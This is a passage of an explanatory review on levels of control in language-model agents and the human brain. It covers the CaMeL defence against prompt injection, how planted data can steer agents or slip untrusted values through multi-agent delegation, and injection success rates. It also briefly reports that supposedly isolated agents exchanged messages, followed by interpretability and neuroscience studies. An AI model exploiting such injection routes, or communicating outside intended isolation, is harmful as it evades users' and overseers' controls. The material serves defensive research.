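This protects the choice of actions, but the quarantined model can still return a false value, such as the wrong address for a message. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this weakness with a system called CaMeL. The table summarises CaMeL's parts as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

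| Part | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, a language model | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | Write a program for the task |
| Quarantined model | Untrusted text that the program sends it | Return values in a fixed format |
| Interpreter, ordinary software | The program, the values and their labels | Run the program, call tools and refuse forbidden calls |

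Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The planner writes a program that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against human-written policies before each tool call. A policy that forbade sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block this message even if the address were correct, so someone would have to confirm the address or relax the policy.

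The guarantee about actions follows from what the planner reads. Let u be the user's request, d the untrusted data and P(u) the program. Since d is not an input to the planner, the same program runs whatever d contains:

calls made ∈ paths(P(u)), for every d.

The data can affect which path the interpreter takes through the program and what values it passes to the tools, but it can't add a path. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. It does not prevent misleading data from sending the agent down the wrong planned path, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Policies on values can limit the damage, but they are hard to write for an agent that works by clicking on a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

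CaMeL also partly addresses the objection that a written plan may not match the agent's behaviour, because its interpreter executes the plan directly and the plan determines which calls are possible. Software can also check the plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a tool that examines every path through them. If a policy forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the model checker searches for a path that breaks this rule. If it finds one, the planner receives the path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

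CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its guarantee does not automatically extend to a hierarchy. An orchestrator's program can insert a value from an untrusted source into a subagent's instructions. The subagent's planner then treats that value as part of a trusted request, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, splits every delegation into a message for the subagent's planner and a set of variables that the planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

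The interpreter has to enforce this without gaps, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss some indirect dependencies. Designers also have to verify that any intended separation holds in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages.

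### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a standard test, with comparable task performance. Later evaluations found larger drops in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extra separation in multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models, differences small enough to be due to chance.

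Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before it had any results. When a result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one. CaMeL's design therefore gives up much of the benefit that Aghzal and colleagues found in replanning. In other failures, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the change.

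The drawbacks of separating the levels are greater when a task is hard to predict. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

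Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the benefit on a version of AgentDojo for hierarchies, with 949 cases of planted instructions per model. On average, the agents followed the planted instructions in 12.9 per cent of cases without a defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the improvement came from separating planning from untrusted text inside each agent. GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction without a defence, so CaMeL could only help it against attacks the test did not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues think such protection is still needed, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

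### Finding the decision that caused a failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of failed runs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The broken billing function involves at least two of these, since the orchestrator left out a condition and nobody checked the interface. The taxonomy helps designers recognise common faults, but it doesn't identify the step that caused a particular failure.

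Finding that step is called failure attribution, and researchers define the responsible step in different ways. Suppose the orchestrator writes the incomplete brief at step 3, the subagent renames the function at step 40, and the orchestrator accepts and releases the work at step 60. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure, which is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, which is step 60, because the orchestrator could still have checked the interface until then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps may be decisive. In this example, correcting step 40 would also have prevented the failure.

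Researchers usually report two scores, step accuracy and agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the share of failures for which a method finds the right step, and agent accuracy as the share for which it finds the right agent. If the same agent took steps 3 and 60, a method that chooses step 60 when the correct answer is step 3 has the right agent but the wrong step.

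Shaokun Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested ways of tracing errors on Who&When, their 2025 collection of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Newer methods do better. Zhu (2026) reports that *StepFinder* identifies the step more accurately on the same records than methods that ask a language model to find the error, and takes 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them.

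Even an unreliable guess about which step caused a failure can be useful if people can test it. They can restart the run just before the suspected step, correct the mistake and see whether the task now succeeds. *E³-Orch* already branches runs in a similar way to train an orchestrator. A language model's choices vary from run to run, so one successful replay could be luck. Each suspected step therefore needs several replays with the correction and several without it. The environment must also be restored to its earlier state, which is easy for a copy of a code base but impossible once the agent has sent an email.

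## Do language models already contain levels of control?

Researchers can change a language model's internal state and see how its output changes. Some of these experiments suggest that a model selects a goal before it writes the words that lead there. If so, a flat agent may already have a kind of upper level inside its network, which would help explain why the trained flat agents in *HiPER* worked on one subgoal at a time.

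### What would count as evidence

An internal state would be good evidence of an upper level if it met four conditions:

- it represents a goal, meaning a result that later outputs should bring about;
- it persists while smaller choices change;
- editing it alters those choices;
- researchers can tell it apart from the states it governs.

In the database migration, the written instruction to move the billing package meets all four criteria. It specifies a result, it stays in the subagent's context for up to 300 tool calls, and rewriting it would send the subagent to different files. Its text is also separate from the calls, so the subagent can revise a call without changing the instruction.

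Many findings do not establish that language models contain levels of control. A network that represents rabbits may only be processing a text about rabbits, and a linear probe can find a subgoal that the network never uses. In the small models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, editing a subgoal changed the behaviour, but the metacontroller that decided when to switch subgoals was a network they had added.

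Persistence also needs careful interpretation in a transformer. Once the model has processed a token, its internal state for that token never changes, and later tokens can read it through attention. A state can therefore last a long time without affecting anything, so it is more useful to test whether later choices keep depending on it.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

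When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, removing the comparison with an animal. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

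These are striking results, but they come from a small number of poems and one closed model. Training the tool that finds the features takes days on an expensive processor even for a model of modest size. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, devised a cheaper test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten families of rhymes. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they computed

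s = 1.5 × (mean activation for "pain" lines − mean activation for "sick" lines)

and added s to the residual stream at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Only the weakest rhymers did much worse.

Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

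To measure this, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second could indicate the rhyme. All 23 models produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the old one. Since the first line was the same with or without steering, a subject shared by the two lines can't explain this result. The steering vector may still carry some subject matter of its own, because lines that rhyme with "light" are often about the night.

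Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different tool and found the same pattern in a newer Claude model. Given a first line ending in "night", the model finished with "the coming fight". When they replaced its internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

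### A plan or a by-product?

There is another explanation for information that appears before the model needs it. Training reduces the total error in predicting every token of a text,

L = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

A language model's internal state at an early token affects its prediction of the next word and, through attention, of all later words. Training may therefore favour a state because it helps predict later words, which is planning in the ordinary sense. But the information in that state may also be there because it helps predict the next word, and its later usefulness may be a by-product.

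The by-product account easily explains another result in *What's the Plan?*. Maar and colleagues asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models from one noun to the other. All 23 models shifted between "an" and "a" to match. A model can't choose the right article without some idea of the noun, so representing the noun early, which looks like planning, is part of predicting the next word well.

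Rhymes are harder to explain in this way, because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" helps little in choosing "His" as its first word. It may help somewhat, since a line about a hungry animal favours certain openings. Editing a finished model can show what the information does, but not why training put it there. Finding out why would require changing the training itself, for example by preventing errors on later words from adjusting earlier states.

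For control, what the information does matters more than where it came from. Even a by-product guides the model's choices if it selects the words leading up to a rhyme. It is less clear when the model settles on the rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, but it may only change which sound the model has just read. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

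In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of steering's effect to two attention heads. In four couplets, giving these heads their steered outputs in an otherwise unsteered model reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice of the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they make a large difference at only a few places, usually late in the line.

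This fits a model that stores the sound and uses it when the rhyme is near. Such a model looks ahead, but it need not have chosen a particular word at the start. The evidence for early word choice is stronger in Claude 3.5 Haiku because its features represented specific words. The two heads also contributed little when the model answered questions, where a different head seemed to matter most. These results therefore show no sign of a single planning component that handles both tasks.

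The planning in these studies also reaches only a short way ahead. The models plan about one word ahead to choose an article and at most a line ahead to rhyme. In a small extra experiment, Gemma3 27B showed signs of planning an answer several tokens ahead. By comparison, a subagent in the migration pursues one subgoal over about 150,000 tokens.

### States that last for several sentences

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which gives an internal state more time to become detectable. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues looked for states that last through several sentences of this writing (*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, 2026). They compared four ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning, using three sets of mathematics problems and one set of general knowledge questions.

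For each sentence t, they took the activations at its last token and compressed them into a shorter vector zₜ. They then assumed that the model is always in one of K hidden states, and fitted two equations:

- P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ, the probability of moving from state i to state j;
- zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise, the change in activations from one sentence to the next while the model is in state s.

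Each state has its own A and b, which define a rule for how the activations move. A fitting procedure estimates the rules, the probabilities and the most likely state at each sentence. A model with a few states predicted the activations better than one with a single rule, but each additional state improved the predictions less.

The table gives averages over the four sets of problems, with the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second. A rarely used state counts as less than one in the number of states. The last column measures how much the transitions differ from choosing the next state at random.

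| Model pair | Number of states in use | Chance of staying in a state | Difference from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence hardly changed in two of the four pairs. In the Llama pair it rose from 0.70 to 0.82, so an average state lasted 1/(1 − 0.82) = 5.6 sentences instead of 3.3. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the last column, which increased in every pair, but that measure is closely tied to the other two. If staying in the same state is the only move more likely than chance, the measure equals the probability of staying minus 1/K. With K as the number of states in use, this formula reproduces all eight values in the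 column to within 0.02. The column therefore gives little separate evidence that reasoning models move between states in a more organised order.

The states depend on the order of the text, since persistence fell sharply when Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, and the switching model then predicted worse than a single rule. The difference between ordinary and reasoning models also remained when they used only problems that both had solved. However, each model wrote its own text, so a reasoning model that spends several sentences calculating and then several checking would produce lasting states simply because its text has long sections. When another language model labelled the sentences, the states tended to match such stages. A stage such as "checking" is not quite a goal, because it doesn't specify the outcome the model is working towards.

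Two tests went beyond describing the activations, but only one of them changed the language model. In the other, the state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the state labels in their fitted equations, and the equations then predicted the activations less well. This shows that the labels carry information about the activations. Because the test left the language model unchanged, it does not show what the states cause.

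In the transplant test, Harrasse and colleagues intervened at intervals to nudge an ordinary model's activations towards the transitions typical of its reasoning counterpart. The ordinary model then solved some hard problems that it had consistently failed. This is causal evidence that the overall pattern of transitions matters. It is weaker evidence for the individual states, because a nudge towards a better model's activations could help in other ways. A more specific test would be to switch the model from one state to another, say from calculating to checking, and see whether it starts to check its work.

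Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning favours lasting states because it rewards whole solutions. This explanation doesn't fit their sample well, since three of the four reasoning models learned by imitating text from a stronger model. They also make no claim about tool use or long tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents.

### Corrections from an added controller

*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (February 2026) has clearer causal evidence, but for something further from an upper level. Its system, STIR, samples several attempts at each training problem and scores them by

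R = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus a penalty for length.

At each paragraph break, it averages the activations of the good attempts and of the bad ones. The difference between the two averages is a latent action, a vector that should move a failing attempt towards a successful one. STIR stores a varied selection of these vectors. When the model later reaches a paragraph break on a new problem, the system works as follows:

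1. It finds stored situations that resemble the model's current activations.
2. It tries the most promising vectors on a short continuation and checks whether each makes the model more confident.
3. It adds the best vector to the residual stream, or does nothing if the model already seems to be on a good path.

Across four models and six sets of problems, STIR raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 7.5 per cent and cut token use by up to 35 per cent. Changing the activations therefore changes how the model reasons. But each vector corrects the reasoning at one moment, and STIR chooses again at the next break. Ordinary software outside the network does the comparing, selecting and holding back. STIR shows that a language model responds to an upper level of this kind, but gives no reason to think the model already had one.

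### A shared workspace inside the network

Gurnee and colleagues studied which concepts a model can talk about and reason with. They took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which specialised processes share information by posting it where all the others can use it. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce each word, either immediately or later. For layer l, it computes

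J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], with t′ ≥ t,

which is the average effect of a small change at token t on the last layer's state at that token and later ones. The average covers a thousand prompts, so J captures what a direction usually leads the model to say, whatever the current text. Applying J to an activation h and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from its middle layers include "spider". Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

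They use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations but has an outsized effect. In one test, they split the representation of a hidden step into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they held the J-space fixed while swapping the outside part, the figure fell to 6 per cent.

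Different processes in a language model can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" inside a model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps were less reliable across a wider range of concepts, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

Some processes, such as the one that keeps a model writing in Spanish, don't use the J-space at all. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage after its "Spanish" direction had been replaced with "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

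Gurnee and colleagues found the closest thing to a goal in a game with two choices, A and B. They showed the model its earlier choices, told it whether the last result had made it happy or sad, and had it choose again. The middle layers contained words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two flipped the model's choice. But the model only had to answer once, with a single letter, so the game didn't test whether the strategy would last.

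Other experiments tested whether concepts persist in the J-space. When the model was instructed to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its J-space as it copied. The concept persisted during an unrelated task, but it didn't control the output, since the copied words stayed the same. In lists of words, a category such as animals remained in the J-space for a block of 20 words and disappeared within a few words of a new category. A goal would have to persist through that kind of distraction. However, the model wasn't instructed to keep the earlier category in mind, so this doesn't show that it couldn't.

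### Why a workspace is not a hierarchy

Suppose the agents in the migration share a document that they can all read and add to. It records that billing has moved, that times now arrive in UTC, and that nobody may change the public interface. The document helps the agents coordinate but gives none of them authority over another. Only the rule about the interface restricts what they may do, and someone had to decide on that rule.

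The J-space mixes its contents in the same way. "Spider" is an intermediate fact used to reach an answer, while "switch" is closer to an instruction, and the lens shows both as words in a list. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts and can't show how they relate or what roles they play. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, so the component that a hierarchy would need to choose its goals remains unexplained.

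The middle layers of a language model hold more abstract material than the last few, which determine the next word. This difference is weak grounds for treating the two groups as upper and lower levels of control, because both run exactly once per token, and the middle layers pass on facts and half-finished calculations as well as anything like a goal.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Two of these differences also count against reading the J-space as an upper level. The J-space has no units of its own, because the same units carry its contents and everything else. It also largely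 lacks recurrent activity, the feedback that keeps information active in the brain's workspace, so a transformer has to recompute a thought or look it up again.

They also questioned whether the J-space is as limited as a workspace should be, since it can hold around 25 word directions at once. Further analysis suggested that many of these directions belong to the same idea. With lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

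The main experiments used Anthropic's own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose commentary appears in the same collection, replicated some of the findings on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another. These checks make it less likely that the lens works only on Claude, but they don't test for hierarchy.

### Planning, persistence and separate controllers

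The table applies the four conditions to each line of work.

| Finding | Represents a goal | Persists | Editing changes choices | Distinct from what it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rhymes | Yes, a word or a sound | For one line | Yes | Partly, with two heads carrying much of it in one model |
| States in reasoning models | A stage of work | For about three to six sentences | Yes for the overall pattern, unclear for single states | No, each state is a pattern in the activations as a whole |
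| Latent actions | No, a correction | Until the next paragraph break at most | Yes | Only because researchers added the controller |
| Workspace | Sometimes | Yes, but not yet while controlling a series of choices | Yes | Distinct directions, but shared units |

There is good evidence that language models plan over short distances. Several methods show, across many models, that information about a coming word affects the words before it, whether or not training put that information there for that purpose. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because the states that last longest are either stages of work or thoughts that don't change the output. None of these studies found a separate controller, a part of the network that sets goals for the rest and determines when they change.

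A flat agent may not need a separate level of control to hold its goal, because it can write the goal into its context and reread it at every step. The network then only has to look up the goal, as the attention heads described in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* seem to do.

A stronger test for an internal upper level would use an agent that never writes its subgoals down. Researchers could let it start looking for a cup in ALFWorld, change the internal state that seems to represent the cup, and watch the next ten or twenty actions. If the agent searched for a plate instead, opening different cupboards and going to the sink once it had found one, the state would be acting as a subgoal. If it took one odd action and then went back to looking for the cup, the state would be closer to a momentary representation than to a subgoal.

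## How is control organised in the human brain?

For decades, neuroscientists have looked for levels of control in the human brain, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. A region can be active while someone plans without directing anything, so researchers also study patients with brain damage, briefly disrupt regions with magnetic stimulation, and estimate how activity in one region affects activity in another.

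The effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex show that it helps people act on instructions they understand. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, describes patients with such damage who grasped an examiner's hands whenever he placed them in theirs. If he asked them not to, they said they knew they shouldn't but couldn't help it.

Experiments with monkeys suggest that the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex has a more specific role in working memory. A monkey watches someone hide a reward in one of two wells, waits behind a screen for five to ten seconds, and then chooses a well. Monkeys with damage to this region do no better than chance, but they choose correctly if there is no delay. Many neurons in the region stay active throughout the wait and seem to keep a record of where the reward is. Later work suggests that many neurons can maintain the memory together over time, so it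 does not depend on any single neuron firing continuously.

### The cascade model

In 2003, Koechlin, Ody and Kouneiher proposed that different parts of the frontal lobe use different kinds of information to choose an action. Levy uses the example of a doorbell to explain this proposal, called the cascade model. The numbers refer to Brodmann areas, regions that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann distinguished by how their cells are arranged.

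- Sensorimotor control: the bell rings at your home and you open the door. The stimulus alone determines the response. The model assigns this to the premotor cortex and its neighbour (areas 6 and 8), at the back.
- Contextual control: the bell rings at a friend's home and you leave the door to your friend. The response depends on the present setting. This involves areas 44 and 45, further forward.
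- Episodic control: your friend has gone out and asked you to answer the door. The response depends on an earlier event. This involves areas 9 and 46, further forward again.

The bell sounds the same each time, but in the third case nothing in the room shows what to do. According to the model, the region that holds the friend's request influences the region that handles the setting, which in turn influences the choice of movement.

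Koechlin later added a fourth function, branching, and assigned it to the frontopolar cortex (area 10), at the very front of the brain. Branching lets a person interrupt a complex task, do another, and resume the first at the right point. For example, someone who answers the door halfway through a recipe needs branching to remember which ingredients are already in the bowl.

In the original experiment, people responded to coloured stimuli during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. At the lowest level, the colour determined the response. At the middle level, the colour determined which task to do, and the task determined the response. At the highest level, the meaning of the colour also depended on the current block of trials. Higher levels of control involved regions further forward in the brain.

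### Rules that select other rules

Badre and D'Esposito explained a similar pattern differently in 2007. They proposed that regions differ in how abstract the rules they handle are. A first-order rule links a stimulus to a response, a second-order rule determines which first-order rule applies, and so on.

Suppose your friend leaves a note on the door asking you to answer the door. The request is now part of the present setting, so under the cascade model, following it requires only contextual control. But the note still overrides the usual rule about other people's doors, so the rule is as abstract as before. The two accounts therefore differ in their predictions for the note, but not for the spoken request.

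Vogelsang and D'Esposito (2018), in *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, describe the four tasks that Badre and D'Esposito used:

1. Response: the colour of a square indicates which button to press.
2. Feature: the colour indicates which feature to look for in an object, such as a particular orientation.
3. Dimension: the colour indicates whether to compare two objects by shape, texture or another property.
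4. Context: the property that each colour stands for changes between blocks.

Harder tasks generally produce more brain activity, so Badre and D'Esposito varied the number of competing choices within each task. They designed the easiest version of each task to match the middle version of the task below it. This helped them separate the effect of abstract rules from the effect of difficulty.

The table compares the two accounts. The regions in each row are close together but not identical.

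| Approximate region, back to front | Cascade model | Rule-abstraction model |
|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | The stimulus determines the response | Response task |
| Just in front of the premotor cortex | The present setting matters | Feature task |
| Middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex | An earlier event matters | Dimension task |
| Frontopolar cortex | Branching, added later | Context task |

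Many later imaging studies found a similar order with other tasks, but they did not settle what the order represents. Badre and Desrochers (2019) explain in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes* that the more abstract tasks also tended to require people to remember information for longer and relate more features to one another. Any of these demands could have moved the activity toward the front of the brain.

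*The Function and Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2012) tested the two accounts against each other. Every region it examined was more active when people had to use information from earlier in a block, as the cascade model predicts. But Badre and Desrochers cite it as one of several studies in which the location of activity depended more on the timing of changes to working memory than on the level of the rule. They conclude that no single kind of abstraction accounts for how the regions are ordered.

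### What brain damage shows

Imaging can't show whether a region is necessary for a task, so in 2009 Badre and colleagues gave their four tasks to 12 patients with frontal lobe damage. If upper levels work through lower ones, damage to a lower level should also impair performance on the more abstract tasks, while damage to an upper level should leave performance on the simpler tasks intact.

The results fitted this prediction. The probability that a patient had a deficit on any given task was 62 per cent. It rose to 91 per cent if the patient had a deficit on a simpler task, but only to 76 per cent if the deficit was on a more abstract one. Vogelsang and D'Esposito call the second increase weak. With only 12 patients, the exact percentages are uncertain.

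*Testing the model of caudo-rostral organization of cognitive control in the human* (Azuar, 2014) reports a similar test of the cascade model in 26 patients. Patients with premotor damage did worse than healthy people at all three levels of control. Damage to the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired the upper two levels, and damage further forward impaired only the highest.

This pattern does not prove that the front regions direct those behind them. As *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* (2017) points out, the highest-level task in Azuar's study also included the lower-level ones. A patient who had trouble linking colours to responses would do badly on every task that required it, whether or not the brain had levels of control. Poor colour vision would produce the same pattern, but that would not show that the prefrontal cortex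 directs colour vision. The 2009 study is less open to this objection because it varied the difficulty within each level.

Reviews also disagree about the direction of influence in the cascade model. Vogelsang and D'Esposito describe control passing from front to back. Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, say that more abstract processes rely on information from less abstract ones. The lesion results fit both descriptions, because damage at the back could either prevent the front regions from acting or deprive them of information.

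In *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, Nee and D'Esposito used magnetic stimulation to disrupt one region of the lateral prefrontal cortex at a time. Their task separated three demands that earlier tasks had combined. Stimulating the back of the cortex impaired the most concrete kind of control, stimulating the middle impaired an intermediate kind, and stimulating the front impaired the most abstract. This is good evidence that the regions do different jobs, but weaker evidence about which region directs the others.

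### How the regions influence one another

Koechlin and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate influences between brain regions from their fMRI data. During the episodic task, a region near area 46 had more influence on one near area 44. During the contextual task, the region near area 44 influenced the premotor cortex. They found no directed influence between these regions during the simplest task.

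Voytek and colleagues found similar results in recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. Slow rhythms in the lateral prefrontal cortex predicted the strength of fast activity in motor regions better than the reverse, and the link became stronger as the task became more abstract. Both studies found influence running from front to back, but neither established that the frontmost region was at the top of the hierarchy.

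Nee and D'Esposito (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, examined the whole region in 24 people. Participants saw letters in different positions on a screen. In the basic verbal task, they decided whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet". In the spatial version, they decided whether each position followed the last in a tracing of a star. After a few trials, a new frame told them to do one of the following:

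- Control: continue the basic task.
- Restart: begin the sequence again. This requires contextual control, because the rule for a correct answer changes.
- Delay: remember the current place in the sequence while answering "no" to everything that appears. This requires temporal control, or holding information for later use.
- Dual: start a new sequence while remembering the place in the old one. This requires both kinds of control.

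Temporal control activated the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, contextual control activated the middle, and selecting the relevant feature (a letter or a position) activated the back. Difficulty can't easily explain the activity at the front, because that region responded in both the easiest condition, Delay, and the hardest, Dual. Activity also differed between letters and positions in the back and middle regions, but not at the front.

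Nee and D'Esposito then used dynamic causal modelling, which fits a model of how activity in each region affects the others. They reasoned that a region at the top should send more influence than it receives. In simplified form, the score for region i is

Hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢ→ⱼ − Σⱼ wⱼ→ᵢ,

where wᵢ→ⱼ is the strength of the influence of region i on region j. Suppose the middle region influences the front with strength 0.4 and the back with strength 0.5, and receives 0.2 from the front and 0.3 from the back. Its score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while the other two regions each score −0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

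The middle region ranked highest in the hierarchy, contrary to the usual view. Influences towards it also increased when the task became more demanding, as they might if it combined plans from the front with details from the back. Tracing studies in macaques likewise found that area 46 had more outgoing connections relative to incoming ones than the regions on either side of it. However, part of the human frontopolar cortex has no clear equivalent in macaques.

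These scores are only indirect evidence of authority. A region can influence many others and receive almost nothing from them without controlling them, just as a smoke alarm affects everyone in a house without being in charge. The lesion and stimulation studies mostly tested which tasks each region supports, so they don't show whether one region controls the others.

### Matching gradients in frontal and parietal cortex

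The parietal cortex, which lies behind the frontal lobes, works with the prefrontal cortex to control behaviour. Nee (2021), in *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control*, reanalysed the data from the 2016 study together with a second sample of 25 people. He found that in both regions, more abstract control activated areas further from those that handle sensation and movement.

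Activity in the areas closest to sensation and movement was related to how quickly people responded at the time. Activity in the areas farthest from sensation and movement was related to how quickly they responded later, when they needed the information they had been holding in mind. Activity in the areas in between tended to be related to both.

Areas at either end of the gradient excited areas at the same level but suppressed those at other levels, while areas in the middle excited areas at every level. This suggests that the ends keep present actions and future plans separate, while the middle integrates them. People with stronger integration also tended to have higher cognitive ability, though this correlation does not show that one caused the other.

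The change from one end to the other may not be smooth. Choi and colleagues compared the activity from Badre and D'Esposito's tasks with networks identified in people at rest. Three networks accounted for the differences between levels in both the frontal and the parietal cortex. Badre and Nee (2017), in *Frontal cortex and the hierarchical control of behavior*, reviewed imaging studies and proposed three zones instead of a continuous gradient. The back zone selects movements from simple cues, the middle zone selects rules according to context, and the front zone uses an internal model of the situation, such as a memory of a task still to be done.

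### Is the frontmost region at the top?

If regions are ranked by abstraction, the frontopolar cortex is a strong candidate for the top. It responds when people hold a plan for later, consider options they didn't choose, or compare relationships between things. But the most abstract region need not control the others, and the connectivity results suggest that control comes from the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Vogelsang and D'Esposito therefore distinguish a hierarchy of representation, with the frontopolar cortex at the top, from a hierarchy of control, with the middle region at the top.

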